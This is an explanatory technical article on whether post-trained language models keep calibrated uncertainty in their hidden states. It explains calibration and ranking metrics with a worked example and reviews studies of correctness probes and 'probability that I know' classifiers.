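# Whether post-trained language models keep calibrated uncertainty in their hidden states

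## Calibration, ranking, and what post-training may have changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text passes through a stack of layers, about thirty in a model of modest size. At each layer, the network computes a vector of a few thousand numbers for every token, called the hidden state. The network then converts the final layer's hidden state into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities.

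Developers first train the network on this prediction task alone, using a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Assistants such as ChatGPT have had further training, called post-training. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes its two classic stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer continues training on curated pairs of instructions and responses. In preference tuning, the developer uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better, and trains the model to make the better one more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a learned reward, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly. Many recent models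 also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward depends on whether the final answer is right.

Post-trained models are more useful than base models and, on many tests, more accurate. They also tend to be overconfident, meaning that their answers are wrong more often than the probabilities they assign would imply. Post-training may have erased information the network once held about when it is likely to be wrong, or that information may remain in the hidden states but be distorted before it reaches the output. If it remains, a small classifier that reads the hidden states could flag doubtful answers with little compute and no change to the model. Otherwise, such a classifier cannot help, and the developer has to change the training.

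### Reading confidence from outside the network

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) lists three ways to measure a model's confidence without examining its hidden states: the probability of the chosen answer, the consistency of repeated answers, and the confidence the model states when asked.

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its own answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the letter it picks. For longer answers, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long sentences score low regardless of quality, and researchers often take the geometric mean per token instead. Paraphrase is a worse problem, because the model splits its probability between equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues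 therefore gave the model lettered options in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic. For open questions they used P(True), the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is true.

Another way to handle paraphrase is to sample many answers and group them by meaning. A language model normally draws its tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use a second model to group the sampled answers, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. The confidence is the share of samples in the largest group. Semantic entropy, a related measure, is how spread out the samples are across the groups, and a high value signals uncertainty.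 Both differ from sampled accuracy, the share of samples that are correct. Sampled accuracy requires an answer key, so researchers can use it as a standard of comparison, but it cannot be used to warn users about unreliable answers.

Verbalized confidence is what the model states in words or as a number when asked. It is the only kind most users see, and it depends heavily on how the question is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The formats barely agreed on which questions deserved more confidence, with rank correlations between them of 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07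 (1 would be perfect agreement). On the 0 to 100 scale, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, and in 27% of those cases the model passed when given the option. The only base model in the set used essentially two of the five labels, which prevented the planned comparison with its post-trained counterpart.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate measures of how good a confidence score is. A score is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values.

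The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and an ECE of 0 is perfect. ECE depends on conventions that vary between papers. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin and count only the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses bins of equal width and counts all four options of every question. ECE values from different papers are therefore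 not strictly comparable, and comparisons within a single paper are more reliable.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a constant 0.5 earns 0.25.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

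### A hundred questions

Suppose three models give the same answers to 100 questions and differ only in the confidence they attach to each answer. Each model gets 45 of the 50 easy questions right and 20 of the 50 hard ones, for a total of 65 right and 35 wrong.

| | Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.165 |
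| Model B | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.270 |
| Model C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.343 |
| Model C, score replaced by 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because it gets 45 of 50 easy questions right at 90% confidence and 20 of 50 hard questions right at 40% confidence. To calculate its AUROC, we compare its confidence in each right answer with its confidence in each wrong one, which gives 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs. In 1,350 pairs, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question, so the right answer has higher confidence. In 825 pairs, both answers are from the same group and tie. In the remaining 100, the right answer has lower confidence. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,350 + 825/2) / 2,275 ≈ 0.77.

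Model B is badly overconfident. It is off by 0.09 on the easy questions and by 0.45 on the hard ones, which averages to 0.27. Its AUROC is still 0.77, because it puts the same questions on top. A developer with some questions whose answers are known could learn to read B's 0.99 as 0.90 and its 0.85 as 0.40, and would then have Model A. (Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, would not be enough here. On a yes-or-no score it pulls values toward 0.5 without ever crossing it, and 0.85 has to come down to 0.40. The scores need a shift as well.)

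Model C gives every answer a confidence of 0.99. Its ECE of 0.34 is only a little worse than B's, but the score doesn't indicate which answers to doubt. Replacing 0.99 with 0.65, the model's overall accuracy, lowers ECE to 0 but leaves AUROC at 0.5. The new score matches the average accuracy but still can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so a low ECE alone is not evidence of self-knowledge.

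The difference matters when a system uses the scores to decide which answers to give. If it withholds every answer with confidence below 0.9, Models A and B both answer only the easy questions. Their error rate drops from 35% to 10%, but they also withhold 20 correct answers. Model C answers every question at that threshold, and any other threshold would make it answer either all of them or none.

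The Brier score combines calibration and ranking, so it is a useful summary but doesn't show which of the two caused a poor score. Model B's confidence separates easy questions from hard ones, yet it scores worse than a constant confidence of 0.65. Ghosh and colleagues use a decomposition from weather forecasting in which the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, and here it is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 in every case. Models A and B both have a resolution of 0.0625, so the difference between their Brier scores comes entirely from reliability, which is 0 for A and 0.105 for B.

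The same problem occurs in real measurements. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on 842 test questions, of which the models got 28% right. After calibration, stated confidence had the lowest ECE, 0.037, compared with 0.050 for a classifier trained on the hidden states to predict whether sampled answers would disagree, and 0.070 for agreement among samples. But stated confidence also had the worst Brier score and the worst resolution, 0.032, compared with 0.052 for the classifier and 0.064 for sample agreement. In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, the calibrated stated confidence never went above 0.50 and stayed near the average, much like the constant 0.65.

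An AUROC of 0.77 is realistic. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual question answering and found most AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a system with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate discards 52% of its right answers if it abstains often enough that only 5% of the answers it gives are wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still discards about 28%.

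### The overconfidence finding

Next-token training gives a reason to expect base models to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if a model were 70% confident on a class of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from its most likely answers, and long training should already have made such an easy improvement. Preference tuning doesn't create this pressure. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the preference-tuning objective pushes probability onto the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer is correct.

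In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. An RLHF-tuned version was apparently miscalibrated, though adjusting the temperature largely fixed this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. The base model's curve is close to the diagonal, which represents perfect calibration, but the post-trained model's curve is visibly off it. Later that year, He and colleagues found that every aligned Llama model they tested had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model, and that confidence rose at each stage of tuning. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes most of the loss of calibration to instruction tuning and finds that RLHF adds little.

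The pattern persists in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Accuracy and ECE both rose in all six pairs. The tuning itself raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and using the chat format in the prompt added nearly 0.03. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% and ECE from 0.066 to 0.167. For the smallest Gemma 3, ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.421. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports changes in the same direction in every language tested. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 trivia questions. ECE was between 0.02 and 0.10 in the base models and between 0.26 and 0.40 in the post-trained versions, which also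 made 10 to 35 times as many near-certain errors. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points, so part of the rise in ECE comes from more mistakes rather than more confidence.

Almost all of this evidence concerns open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Conclusions about whether the largest commercial systems behave the same way are mostly extrapolation.

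Proskurina and colleagues measured calibration in three model pairs on three benchmarks. After tuning, ECE from token probabilities got worse in all nine comparisons, but ECE from verbalized confidence improved in six. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is the clearest case. On a set of grade-school science questions, its accuracy was 82.2% both before and after tuning, while its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% and its verbalized ECE fell from 33% to 8.5%. Both ECE values are almost equal to the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. Tuning moved average stated confidence closer to average accuracy, as replacing 0.99 with 0.65 does for Model C in the hundred-question example. This could happen whether ranking improved, worsened or stayed the same.

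### Three things that could have happened

Suppose a base model behaves like Model A, and after post-training its output is overconfident. There are three possibilities.

The first possibility is that post-training distorted the scale. The output confidences are then inflated, like Model B's, but they still rank the questions in the same order. AUROC at the output is therefore as high as before, and a rescaling learned on a few hundred labelled answers is enough to restore calibration.

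Alternatively, post-training may have removed the ranking from the output but left it in the hidden states. The output then looks like Model C's, but the hidden states still differ between questions the model tends to get right and questions it tends to get wrong. Researchers can test for this with a correctness probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict whether the model's answer is right. In this case, the probe still reaches about 0.77 while the output is at 0.5.

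In the "loss everywhere" case, the output looks like Model C's and the probe also does no better than chance. Post-training has removed the information, so it can't be recovered from the network.

ECE does not distinguish these cases. B and C have similar values (0.27 and 0.34), and the increases that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured are consistent with all three cases. AUROC at the output distinguishes a distorted scale from the two kinds of loss, and a probe's AUROC distinguishes between those two. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for a similar reason, because stated and sampled confidence may rank answers well and still be miscalibrated.

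Actual results will rarely be so clean. Ranking can weaken without vanishing, say from 0.77 to 0.70, while the scale is also distorted, and the result can depend on which outside measure is used. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in post-trained ones. Taken alone, that result nearly matches Model C. But the analysis covers near-certain errors, where repeated samples are least likely to disagree, so it may overstate the loss on ordinary questions. It also does not test token probabilities. Post-training also changes which answers are right. If it corrects the mistakes that were easiest to spot, AUROC over the remaining ones will fall even if the model's information about itself has not changed.

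A good AUROC can also be interpreted in more than one way. Model A's 0.77 comes entirely from separating easy questions from hard ones. All fifty easy answers have the same confidence of 0.90, so it can't distinguish the five wrong ones from the rest. A classifier with no access to the model's hidden states could match that AUROC if hard questions were worded differently from easy ones. Ghosh and colleagues found that, at the layer where their probes first became informative, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well in nine of eleven tests on factual recall. To show that a post-trained model has kept information about its own errors, a probe has to beat both that kind of classifier and the model's output.

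## How a correctness probe is built, and where its calibration comes from

A researcher builds a correctness probe by running the model on questions with known answers, recording the hidden states, and fitting a formula that turns a hidden state into a probability that the model's answer is right. Most of the evidence on whether post-trained models keep information about their own errors comes from such probes, so it matters how much of a probe's performance comes from the hidden states and how much from the fitting.

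### Collecting and labelling answers

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They collected about 10,000 answers from each model to short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA. Another language model compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. Qwen3-14B got 73.5% right.

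When answers are graded wrongly, the probe learns to predict the grading errors too. Xi and colleagues checked a sample of 200 graded answers, and simple string comparison disagreed with 19 of the grades. String comparison was wrong in 18 of those cases, usually because the model had worded a right answer differently from the reference. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, probed five post-trained models and labelled their factual answers by exact match, after cleaning up the formatting. Exact match takes less work, but it probably marks some right answers wrong.

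The researcher also decides the mix of right and wrong answers. *LUMOS* (2026) uses one right and one wrong answer to every question, so half of the examples are right regardless of the model's accuracy. This pairing means that a classifier can't beat chance by picking up only how hard a question looks. But the resulting probabilities apply to a model that is wrong half the time. If the model is right 73.5% of the time and nothing else differs, a probe output of 0.5 corresponds to a 73.5% chance of being right. Kale capped the larger class at 65% in both the training and test data, so those ECE values also refer to an adjusted mix.

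### Choosing a token and a layer

Qwen3-14B produces a vector of 5,120 numbers for every token at each of its 40 layers, so the researcher has to choose which vector to use. A probe at the end of the question can only forecast whether the model will succeed, because the model hasn't written anything yet (a later section covers classifiers built for this purpose). A probe on the tokens of the answer, such as "Paris", can respond to the particular answer. The last token of the response comes after everything else the model wrote, including any remarks that follow the answer.

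Xi and colleagues compared seven positions, from the first token after the chain of thought to the number the model writes as its confidence. They chose the last token before the answer, when the model has finished reasoning, because it was the only position that worked consistently across both models, all datasets and different sampling temperatures. Kale prompted the model for a confidence figure once before it answered and once after, and used the last token of each prompt. On factual questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.696 before the answer and 0.756 after, and its ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.104.

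### Fitting and testing

The standard probe is a logistic regression:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights with one entry for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant called the intercept. The function $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum into a probability. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimize the log loss over the labelled answers, usually with a penalty on large weights:

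$$L(w,b)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is necessary because a probe with 5,121 parameters and 10,000 examples can easily fit chance patterns in the training set. Kale also compressed each hidden state to 128 numbers before fitting.

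The researcher then repeats the fit for many layers and penalties and keeps the version that does best on validation questions, which are separate from the training and test questions. Xi and colleagues tried 1,760 configurations for Qwen3-14B and chose layer 24. Kale fitted a probe at every eighth layer and kept the one with the lowest validation ECE, while *LUMOS* chooses by AUROC. ECE is a poor criterion because a constant score can have an ECE near 0, as Model C showed, and because ECE is unreliable on small samples. Xi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 test answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on ten random subsets of 500. Kale's validation sets are smaller still, with about 108 questions.

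The last step is to test the chosen probe on new questions. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions with ten answers each, the Qwen3-14B probe had an ECE of 0.015 and an AUROC of 0.948. The model's stated confidence in the same answers had an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.825.

### Training on sampled accuracy

A single right-or-wrong label is a noisy measure of how often a model answers a question correctly. If the model is right half the time, the label of one sampled answer is a coin flip. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) instead uses the model's accuracy over 100 sampled answers to each question as the target. For a question with true accuracy $\mu$, an estimate from $k$ answers has variance $\mu(1-\mu)/k$. At $\mu=0.5$, the standard error is 0.5 with one answer and 0.05 with 100.

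In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) take 50 samples per question and fit a ridge regression, which minimizes squared error with a penalty on the weights. Their probe uses the hidden states at the last token of the question, averaged over all layers, so it predicts the model's success rate on the question rather than the correctness of a particular answer.

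A probe that uses hidden states from before the answer can be trained on the correctness label of one sampled answer or on the average label of many. The expected loss is the same either way because the log loss is linear in $y_i$, and averaging only reduces noise. For a probe that uses hidden states from after the answer, the right target is the label of that answer, because those states depend on which answer the model gave.

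The Brier scores from the two designs are not comparable, though. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected Brier score against single answers equals the Brier score against true accuracy $\mu$ plus the average of $\mu(1-\mu)$. A forecast of 0.5 for a question the model gets right half the time therefore has an expected score of 0.25 by the first measure and 0 by the second.

### Why a fitted probe is calibrated on its own kind of data

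The calibration of a probe follows largely from the way it is fitted. For a single answer, the derivative of the log loss with respect to the intercept $b$ is $p_i-y_i$. The penalty applies only to $w$, so it doesn't affect this derivative. At the minimum, the derivative of the whole loss must be zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i=\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

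The right-hand sum is the number of correct answers, so the probe's average predicted probability on the training set equals the model's accuracy there, whatever the hidden states contain. Xi and colleagues use a loss of this form, with a penalty on the weights but not on the intercept.

The weights add further conditions. For the $j$-th number in the hidden state, the minimum requires

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)\,h_{ij}=-2\lambda w_j$$

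Without a penalty, the right side is zero, so the probe's errors are uncorrelated with every number it uses. If one of those numbers is 1 for history questions and 0 for all others, the average probability must match accuracy on history questions as well as overall. This rules out the broad overconfidence that post-trained models show in their outputs, but it doesn't guarantee an ECE of 0, because the probabilities can still be too high in the middle of the range and too low at the ends.

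### The hundred questions again

In the earlier example, a model answers 50 easy and 50 hard questions and gets 65 right. If its hidden states contain nothing related to correctness, the best probe weights are zero and the best intercept satisfies $\sigma(b)=0.65$, which gives $b\approx0.62$. The probe then assigns every answer a probability of 0.65, so it has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, just like Model C after its 0.99 was replaced by 0.65.

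A feature that is pure noise gives almost the same result. Suppose the probe's only input is a coin flip for each question. The model gets 35 of the 52 heads questions right and 30 of the 48 tails questions right, so the fitted probabilities are 35/52 ≈ 0.67 and 30/48 ≈ 0.63. Summed over all 100 questions, they equal 65, the number of correct answers, and ECE on these questions is exactly 0, although AUROC is only 0.53. On new questions, the model would be right about 65% of the time in both groups, so the probe would be off by about 0.02.

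Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for easy questions and 0 for hard ones. The fit gives $b\approx-0.41$ and a weight of about 2.60, which yields 0.90 on easy questions and 0.40 on hard ones. This reproduces Model A, with an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.77. The hidden state only had to separate the two groups, and the values 0.90 and 0.40 came from the labels. The same fit works without hidden states, since Model B's output confidence separates the two groups just as well.

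Calibration carries over to new questions of the same kind only if the probe hasn't overfitted. An unpenalized probe given a hundred coin flips per question instead of one could almost certainly separate all 65 right answers from the 35 wrong ones. Its probabilities would still add up to 65 on those questions, but on new ones it would be extremely confident and no better than chance. Kale compared four classifiers on the same post-answer hidden states, using 600 training examples. On factual questions, ECE was 0.104 for logistic regression, 0.222 for ridge regression, and 0.331 and 0.392 for small neural networks with one and two layers. Because the hidden states were the same, these differences come from the classifiers, and Kale attributes the networks' poor results to overfitting.

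### What a calibrated probe does not prove

A correctness probe uses the hidden states to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, but much of its calibration comes from the labels used to fit it. A calibrated probe therefore does not by itself show that the model holds calibrated probabilities.

Labels can calibrate output scores too. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it could answer questions from SimpleQA, a hard factual benchmark on which it is right only 3.1% of the time. The probability it gave to "Yes" had a Brier score of 0.601. Isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to map scores to probabilities without reversing their order, reduced this to 0.028. Their hidden-state probe scored 0.031. A constant forecast of 3.1% would score 0.030 or better, so most of the apparent improvement comes from learning that the model is nearly always wrong.

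Miao and Ungar describe the base version of Qwen2.5-7B as encoding "well-calibrated uncertainty information" in a single direction. Their probe's output correlated with sampled accuracy at 0.80, which shows that the hidden states contain graded information about how likely the model is to be right. This is a substantial finding, but a correlation can't show calibration, because halving every prediction would leave it unchanged. The probe's scale came from the accuracies used to train it.

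### Evidence that labels alone cannot produce

Rescaling scores cannot make them better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, so one useful test is whether the probe has a higher AUROC than scores taken from the output. Xi and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence. On TriviaQA, this lowered its ECE to 0.013, slightly below the probe's 0.015, but its AUROC stayed at 0.825, against the probe's 0.948. A classifier that used only response length, hesitation words, token probability and stated confidence reached 0.858. The probe's remaining advantage is harder to explain without information in the hidden states, but most of it comes from separating questions the model can answer from those it can't. Among different answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650.

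*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) makes a stricter comparison on problems with a yes-or-no verdict. It compares probes with the model's logit margin, the difference between the raw output scores of the two candidate answers. It also tests whether shifting the margin by a single constant corrects the model's answers on types of problem left out of the fitting. For a 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on other types of problem was right 95.0% of the time, against 93.2% for the model. The probe found the correct verdict for 63.4% of the 82 problems the model got wrong. The gains are modest, but the probe could not have taken these answers directly from its training labels, which came from other types of problem.

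Calibration on an unseen task is also informative, because the model's accuracy may be very different there. Xi and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe, without refitting, to EntityQuestions, a set of questions about named people, places and things. Qwen3-14B gets only 26.7% of these right. Always predicting 0.735, the constant learned from TriviaQA, would give an ECE of about 0.47, but the probe's was 0.014. The hidden states must have differed in a way that lowered the probe's probabilities by about the right amount. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's ECE of 0.015 on TriviaQA.

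On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same probe still ranked answers well (AUROC 0.864) but was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.398). The average probability it assigned must have been near 0.6, while the model was right 94% of the time.

### The early truth classifiers

Earlier work had found the same split between ranking and scale. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), by Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, later reproduced the work. Azaria and Mitchell's statements covered six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and most of the false ones were made by swapping in a random value, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". They trained the classifier on five topics and tested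 it on the sixth. It averaged 83% accuracy with hidden states from the middle layer of Llama 2 7B, and 54% with features from BERT, an older and smaller language model.

They also tested the method on 245 sentences written by another model, OPT-6.7B. A classifier using that model's last layer had an AUROC of 0.76, but it was only 62% accurate when it called everything above 0.5 true. Raising the cutoff to about 0.87 increased accuracy to 71%. The classifier could still partly rank true sentences above false ones when the model had written them, but 0.5 was no longer a good cutoff. Servedio and colleagues object that random substitutions produce implausible falsehoods that the model would rarely write itself, and that the method never checks whether the model had learned the fact.

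Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt took the labels out of the fitting altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and fits a probe to both hidden states. With $p^+$ and $p^-$ as the probe's probabilities for the two statements, it minimizes the average of

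$$\bigl(p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. The loss uses no correctness labels, so the ranking it produces can't be an artefact of them. However, the researcher has to determine separately which end of the scale means "true". The method helps less with calibration, because the second term rewards probabilities near 0 and 1 even for questions on which the model is unsure. Researchers would still need labelled examples before they could treat an output of 0.7 as a 70% chance.

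## Heads trained to predict whether the model knows the answer

The 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues is the best-known early attempt to predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. It uses two quantities with similar names, P(True) and P(IK).

P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, and it requires no training. The proposed answer usually comes from the model itself, but the prompt doesn't indicate that, so the model is judging a fact about the world.

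A trained classifier computes P(IK), short for "probability that I know", from the question alone. Its target is the fraction of the model's sampled answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers "Thomas Jefferson" in 20 of 30 attempts to name the third US president, and gives wrong names in the other 10. The ideal P(IK) is 20/30, or about 0.67, while the ideal P(True) is 1 for "Thomas Jefferson" and 0 for a wrong name such as "James Monroe". P(IK) gives all 30 answers the same score, so it can help a system decide whether to trust the model on this question but not which of its answers to keep.

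Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) from their 52-billion-parameter model separated right from wrong answers well but was poorly calibrated without worked examples of the task in the prompt. Including 20 examples made calibration reasonable and changed AUROC much less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped on short-answer tasks, but less on code and long mathematical solutions.

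### Training P(IK)

The 2022 experiments used four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. For each TriviaQA question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers and graded them by string comparison. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones entered the training set as 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then attached a value head, a small extra layer that turns the hidden state at the last token of the question into one score.

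The loss was cross-entropy, which with two labels is the same as the log loss used to fit a correctness probe. The 30 copies therefore act like one example labelled 20/30, so the loss on that question is lowest when the head outputs 20/30. However, sampled accuracy doesn't always reflect knowledge. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked numbers at random, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

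The training changed the rest of the network as well as the head. A good P(IK) therefore shows that a model can learn to forecast its own success, but not that its original hidden states already contained the forecast. Probes on a frozen network are better evidence of what those states contain.

Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The scoring counts a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers are right.

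| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On new trivia questions, the larger models' heads were very well calibrated. Outside trivia, the heads could still partly rank questions by whether the model knew the answer, but their probabilities were mostly miscalibrated. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained head had a higher AUROC than on trivia, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the head trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave nearly every question a low score, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting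 0.5. On GSM8K, training on more tasks raised AUROC but changed the head from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

### Hints and source documents

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions came without documents or hints. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

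On GSM8K, the head's score rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Flawed solutions that led to a wrong answer produced lower scores than good hints, but those scores were still somewhat too high. Hints taken from a different problem lowered the score.

The same question got different scores depending on what came before it, so the head can't have learned only which topics tend to be hard. But a person reading the article on Idaho would also expect the question to become easy, so the hints don't establish whether the head responds to the model's own ability or to whether the prompt contains the answer.

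All of this evidence comes from base models. The paper studies RLHF only in a short experiment on multiple-choice calibration, which a later section covers. Kadavath and colleagues warned that some of their methods might work less well on RLHF models.

### Newer classifiers, on post-trained models

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained classifiers on base and post-trained versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. Despite the title, their classifier takes both the question and the proposed answer as input, so it is a trained counterpart of P(True), not P(IK). They compared a small neural network that used the frozen model's last-layer hidden states with versions that also adjusted the model through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

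On multiple-choice MMLU, the frozen version was enough to beat untrained baselines. On an open-ended form of the exam, where the model writes its answer without seeing any options, good results required LoRA. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Training also needed a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's predictions. The penalty lowered average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but barely changed AUROC (70.2% without it, 71.6% with it).

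The weak result for frozen hidden states may be partly due to the choice of layer. Kale found that probes were best calibrated at around layers 16 to 24 and that calibration often got worse in the last layers.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, returned to the question alone and kept the network frozen. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at least five of them post-trained. Their probe is simpler than logistic regression. They average the hidden states at the last token of questions the model goes on to answer correctly, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and of those it gets wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and take the difference, $w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$. The score of a new question is

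$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

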